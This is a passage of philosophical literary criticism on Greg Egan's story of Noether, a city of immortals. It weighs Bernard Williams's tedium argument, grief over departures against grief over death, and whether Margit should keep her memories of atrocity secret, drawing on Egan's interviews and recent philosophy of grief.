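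### What can an invented city prove?

Egan imagined the people of Noether as happy and Čapek imagined Elina as miserable, but neither writer had any real immortals to observe. Greene quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin, who says that we should take anything anyone writes on this subject "with a large grain of salt". Greene also reports A. W. Moore's suggestion that people agree or disagree with Williams according to temperament.

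A fictional case can still bear on Williams's argument, because he claims that an endless life must become intolerable, and a single coherent example of one that doesn't would refute him. Noether comes close to being such an example, but a thousand years is not endless, and we see only a few months of it. The story can make it easier to imagine how an endless life might stay tolerable, and so put the burden of proof back on anyone who thinks it impossible.

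Trisel regards Williams's claim as an empirical one that scientists could test, if people lived to three hundred, by studying their rates of depression and suicide. Egan's story includes an awkward case of each, since Jamil is depressed and Grace kills herself.

Grace is the strongest evidence against Margit in the story. She had agreed with Margit's reasoning, and she despaired anyway once they had won. Greene quotes the philosopher Richard Taylor, who imagined an eternal being whose greatest wish is to build a temple. After ages of toil he finishes it, and Taylor asks, "Now what?" In Williams's terms, Grace had lived for one categorical desire since she was twenty-two, and she had satisfied it.

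So Margit can be right that the victory was worth having, even if Grace had nothing left to live for afterward. But Grace's despair didn't come from living too long. Her life hadn't grown stale through repetition, and a mortal who finishes her life's work at sixty can feel the same despair. Grace's case shows the danger of living for a single cause, which is greater when the cause can be won. Margit's answer is that Grace should have lived long enough to see "that the world hadn't turned to ash". This assumes that new desires would have come, which nobody can now find out, but it is at least an argument for more time.

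Margit admits that she "would have begged for death" if she had stayed much longer among the survivors of her generation. She uses almost the same words to ridicule the old fables about immortals. Egan makes her resemble the characters in those fables, though she blames grief and bad company rather than how long she has lived.

### Does Margit speak for Egan?

Margit speaks for Egan on whether death gives life its meaning. In a 2009 interview for the magazine *Aurealis*, he told Russell Blackford that he was as much in favour of universal immortality as anyone. He told David Conyers the same year that someone who had moved from a country of endemic violence and high infant mortality to a safe one would laugh if asked whether they missed their "precious human frailty". He also told Conyers that he hated the word "transhuman", because it suggests beings we could not understand, when people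 in every age have wanted much the same things. The people of Noether fit this view, since they still enjoy dinners and football.

Egan is less sure than Margit about where meaning comes from. She places the value of life entirely in life itself. When Blackford asked about the loss of ultimate meaning, Egan answered that meaning had never come from God, and that it comes from human nature, thousands of years of history, and the cultures and people around us. Death has been part of all that history, which lends some support to the subtler tragedians, who told Margit that our biology and culture had evolved in the presence of death.

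Egan also did not expect anyone to be literally immortal. In the story, Margit's generation likewise did not know whether anyone could survive the death of the stars. He strongly disagreed with much of the transhumanist movement, whose members want to use technology to overcome human limits. He told Blackford that too many of them assume that anything they want must be practical, and perhaps close at hand, if physics allows it. One wrote to him that it was criminal for intelligent people to work on anything but uploading, the transfer of minds into software. Egan thought this "stupendously naive". He said that if the technology arrived within ten years, the upheaval could make a century of ordinary bloodshed "look like a walk in the park". Margit, by contrast, describes many bad arguments but no war in her account of how people stopped dying.

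## What can immortals still lose, and should they be told about death?

### Leaving

The loss that people in Noether know best is being left, as Chusok leaves Jamil. By custom, people never desert a lover or young children. Everyone else, including parents and grown-up children, gets only hints that someone is going to leave.

Margit tells Jamil that the custom keeps people from suffocating "in a jungle of endlessly growing connections", or breaking up into closed groups that repeat themselves for ever, like actors stuck in one company. Family connections could grow quickly. If each of Jamil's ninety-eight or more children had two children, and each later generation did the same, the tenth generation would contain at least 50,000 people, and all the earlier generations would still be alive. Friends accumulate more slowly, but one new close friend every ten years would have given him a hundred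 by now.

Jamil has also done this to others. He once burnt his own house and left the team he had played in for forty years. As a young man he walked out on his parents, with no idea how much pain this would cause him later, and his children have left him far more often than he has left them. Each departure brings back the earlier ones and, if anything, hurts more. He says that Chusok's departure has left a hole in him that will never be filled, and he means it, although he also knows that he will grow around it.

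Margit explains why people leave, but not why they do it in secret. Leaving after an open farewell would reduce a person's ties just as well. Egan gives no reason for the secrecy, and it does harm here, because Jamil would surely have gone to the dinner if he had known it was the last one.

### Little deaths and Grace's death

Margit calls these departures "little deaths". She says she doesn't mean it as mockery, but she has seen both kinds of loss and promises Jamil they are not the same.

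The clearest difference between losing Chusok and losing Grace is that Chusok can come back. Messages cross the New Territories almost at once. Walking home under the bright images of the planet, Jamil thinks his friend may be in one of the cities overhead and may yet get in touch. He doubts anyone would keep in touch with every town they had lived in, century after century, but whether Chusok does is his own choice. Grace erased her own jewel, so nobody can restore her.

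Chusok also still has a life, perhaps a better one, so his leaving may benefit him even though it harms the friends he left. Grace lost thousands of years she could have had. Margit thinks that dying harmed Grace, even though Grace chose it, because she thinks Grace misjudged what lay ahead. Jamil can hope that he and Chusok will meet again, or at least that Chusok is well, but Margit has nothing left to hope for on Grace's behalf. Jamil is so unused to this kind of loss that when he finds Margit wailing on the floor, he promises that they will fix it, whatever it is.

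Both losses involve fire. Chusok burnt his house, and Grace died in a furnace. Margit lives on the outskirts of the city, yet she is at the embers before dawn. When Jamil asks why she followed the smoke, she says only that Chusok was nothing to her. A reader who knows about Grace can guess that the smell brought Margit there, and that she couldn't bear to watch someone cry over a friend who was still alive. That would make her "Boo hoo" easier to understand, though still cruel.

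The philosophers Matthew Ratcliffe and Louise Richardson, in *Grief over Non-Death Losses* (2023), would only partly agree with her claim that the losses differ in kind. They think of grief as the long process of taking in the loss of possibilities around which a person has organised their life. They drew on a survey about bereavement in which, to their surprise, 29 of the 265 responses were about not having had children, where the main loss was not a death. One woman called it "the death of a future life". A rejected grant application is usually only a disappointment, because few academics build their whole sense of themselves around one. By this test Jamil is certainly grieving, because he had known Chusok for ninety-six years and had expected him to be there next week.

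But Ratcliffe and Richardson also think bereavement is special in one way, because the mourner confronts the complete and irrevocable loss of someone else's possibilities. They contrast this with parents whose grown children leave home. The parents lose something, but they also feel pride and even joy because their children are getting on with their lives. Chusok's departure is closer to the parents' case. So Margit is right that something far worse happened to Grace than to Chusok, but it doesn't follow that Jamil's grief is silly or a different emotion from Margit's.

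Michael Cholbi, in *Grieving Our Way Back to Meaningfulness* (2021), starts from the mourner's "practical identity", the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's term for a description under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living. He argues that we grieve for people in whom we have invested that identity, and that we have lost the relationship as it was. He rejects the Roman philosopher Seneca's advice to replace a lost friend at once, as one would a lost cloak, because something is still missing even if the new friend is just as good. Jamil tells Margit much the same at the embers. He says that nobody is the kindest or the most loyal person, and that it doesn't matter, because "Chusok was Chusok." Among ten quadrillion people he could easily find someone with all of Chusok's virtues, but he would still miss Chusok.

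Cholbi also points out that relationships with the dead can continue, but only on one side. The dead can't make plans with us, accept an apology or forgive us. Jamil could still apologise to Chusok for missing the dinner, if Chusok ever got in touch. Margit has an answer to Grace's despair but can never tell her, because Grace is dead.

A little death may in one respect be the harder of the two. Ratcliffe and Richardson discuss "ambiguous loss", Pauline Boss's term for losses such as a relative's disappearance, which leave people hovering between hope and resignation. Jamil will never be sure that Chusok isn't coming back. He also has no ritual to help him. At the party after the next match, nobody mentions Chusok in his hearing, and when Margit brings flowers for the burnt house, he tells her that people don't usually do that in Noether. It is odd that she brings a funeral custom into this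 world, since she has vowed to keep death out of it and Chusok is still alive.

Her joke that Jamil must be an emotional Swiss cheese also raises a fair question about what centuries of such losses do to a person. Richardson, in *Grief and the Significance of Loss*, argues that losses too small to grieve over individually can add up to one large enough to grieve over. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people lost holidays, church services, swimming and the assumption that the shops would have eggs. Together these could upset someone's sense of how life goes, and Richardson thinks that is enough for grief, though the sufferer may find it hard to say what the grief is about. This might explain Jamil's seven years of sadness. Losing Chusok was serious in itself, but after a thousand years Jamil must also have lost hundreds of neighbours and teammates. This is only a guess, since Jamil himself considers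 such spells meaningless.

### Should Jamil wall off his sadness?

Standing in the river after the first match, happier than he has been for years, Jamil considers making that mood his minimum so that he never has another low spell. Other people live that way, and it seems to do them no harm. His low spells are also hard on his friends. He doesn't believe that we need misery to appreciate happiness, since no sane person drives spikes into their flesh to enjoy the relief of stopping. He doesn't make the change, though he gives no reason against it.

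The philosopher Dan Moller argues, according to Cholbi's *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief* (2018), that our emotions register what is valuable to us, so people who recover from a death very quickly lose touch with how much the dead person mattered. By the same reasoning, if Jamil couldn't feel low at the embers, he would know that he had lost a friend but might not grasp how much he had lost. Cholbi similarly thinks that grief gives mourners a great deal of information about their own commitments, which they need to work out who they can be without the other person. He objects to calling grief a wound because he thinks grief draws our attention to damage that the death has done.

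This defends Jamil's tears over Chusok well, but not his seven years in seclusion. If his sadness was about nothing, he could learn nothing from it. Cholbi himself allows that grief can be so intense, for so many years, that the sufferer can attend to nothing else, and that such grief itself threatens the meaning of life. The ideal partition would allow grief but prevent despair.

Egan doesn't tell us whether people can build a partition that precise, but Ezequiel is a hint that they can. He is always cheerful, and Jamil thinks of him right after thinking about people with partitions, though Egan never says that Ezequiel has one. Ezequiel weeps freely when Jamil tells him about Margit. If he has a partition, it hasn't made him any less sympathetic, and Jamil's refusal of one looks more like a matter of taste.

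However, Jamil's open grief brings Margit to his door to apologise. She could presumably limit her own sadness too, but evidently hasn't, even though she wants to spare everyone else.

### What the border keeps out

The people of Noether already know that death existed. Jamil has heard of the Holocaust, and villains in bad operas still plot murder, but he had always imagined that nobody still living had been through such horrors. When Margit first tells him about the rape and torture, her account is as abstract to him as a theorem. He goes numb only when he realizes that the victim is sitting in front of him. The bare facts are already in Noether's libraries, so Margit is protecting people from meeting someone to whom it happened, and from the grief that would follow.

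Margit has serious reasons for her silence. In the enclaves everyone understood what she had lost, yet living there nearly killed her, which suggests that talking doesn't always help. She also can't take the knowledge back once she has shared it. Her silence isn't selfish, since she suffers most from it. When Jamil asks whether she keeps away because he and his friends can't understand, she answers that she doesn't want them to. Their innocence is close to what she and Grace worked for.

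But the enclaves may have become unbearable partly because they were closed, and not only because people there remembered death. Margit says that moving on saves people in Noether from becoming isolated troupes of actors who churn out the same lines. The enclaves sound very like that, and her husband even wrote the play. If being closed was part of the problem, then telling a few friends who spend their weeks on study and football about death need not have the same result.

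Her silence also does harm, leaving her lonelier than she can bear. She rebuffed Chusok when he tried to befriend her, and Jamil wonders whether that was why he left. She also treats adults as children, though Ezequiel, the most childlike of them, is older than Jamil. He had guessed at the truth anyway, but her silence kept him from comforting her.

### Telling the others

Jamil has two arguments for telling his friends. The first, that Margit never asked him for a promise, is weak. She told him that she had been wrong to speak and would fight to stay silent, and he knows that she is trusting him to respect this, so telling them would break a confidence even without a promise.

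He also argues that he can't leave her to a torture she has inflicted on herself. This is a good reason to help her, but he could have started by talking to her. On the night she confesses, he protests that people like him are not as fragile as she thinks. Over the next eight weeks he keeps playing matches against her, but Egan never shows him raising the point again or asking whether he may tell anyone.

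Jamil's friends have some right to object to Margit deciding for them what they can bear to hear about death, but they have no such right to know what a man did to her in a basement. He controlled everything that happened to her for six months, and one of the few things she can control now is who hears about it. Jamil understands this well enough to fear that his disclosure may feel to her like "a further torture, a further rape".

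Egan leaves open how much Jamil tells. We hear him say only a little to Penina, all of it about Margit's bereavement. He may have stopped there, which would be a smaller betrayal. It turns out better than he feared, but he couldn't have known that, and Margit would have suffered if it had gone badly.

### The river

At the last match, Jamil and his friends take the same risk again, this time with Margit in the middle. When Ezequiel lifts her up after her goal, she laughs, taking it for a celebration. She frowns when Jamil joins in, because he is on the losing side, and looks around nervously when they set off with the match unfinished. Penina tells her to think of it as an invitation only after they have started carrying her. Jamil whispers that they will put her down if she says the word. She shouts at them instead, which ought to be enough, but when he gets ready to lower her, Ezequiel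 catches his arm. So Margit, who once spent six months as a prisoner, stays in the air, weeping, while one player after another tells her what they want.

Egan prepared for this after the first match, when Jamil turned down Chusok's dinner. Ezequiel told Jamil he was worse than Margit, hoisted him onto one shoulder as he backed away, and threw him into the river. This is how the group treats a friend who keeps to himself. Jamil was an old friend and could take it as affection, but the same horseplay comes close to assault when the target is Margit, who has never agreed to be their friend.

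The scene turns when Jamil stops telling Margit what they want and asks what she wants. "Put me down," she says, and he and Ezequiel do it at once. She is then free to walk home, as she has after every other match, when she makes her choice. Although Penina wanted to hear everything about her life, Margit agrees only to a swim. She doesn't say that she forgives Jamil, or that she will ever talk about the past.

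Margit's wish to swim is believable, because she has been desperate for company since she came to Jamil's door and a swim is a small step. A full reconciliation would not be believable, and Egan rushes even this partial one. Five of the friends speak, but we don't hear what they say, and Margit goes from trembling to wanting to swim in a few lines. Jamil never has to answer for what he did. But he and Margit are both alive, so she can still be angry with him later and he can still apologise.

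The players' offer to be Margit's border guards changes the job. Until now she has stood guard alone, protecting them by keeping them ignorant, and she can't do that if they stand beside her. Egan doesn't say what they would guard. They might help her keep the secret from everyone else in the New Territories, in which case she would have company but little else would change. But Christa says that although they can't face what Margit has faced, they want to understand it as much as they can. That suggests guarding against death itself and the kind of grief that consumed the enclaves, and people can do both while knowing what death is.

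Margit also doesn't need them to preserve her story. In our world, others have to carry on the testimony of atrocity survivors, who grow old and die, but Margit can give hers for as long as she likes. She has had no one to be with while she remembers. At the river she will be the beginner, and the people she thinks of as children will have to teach her.
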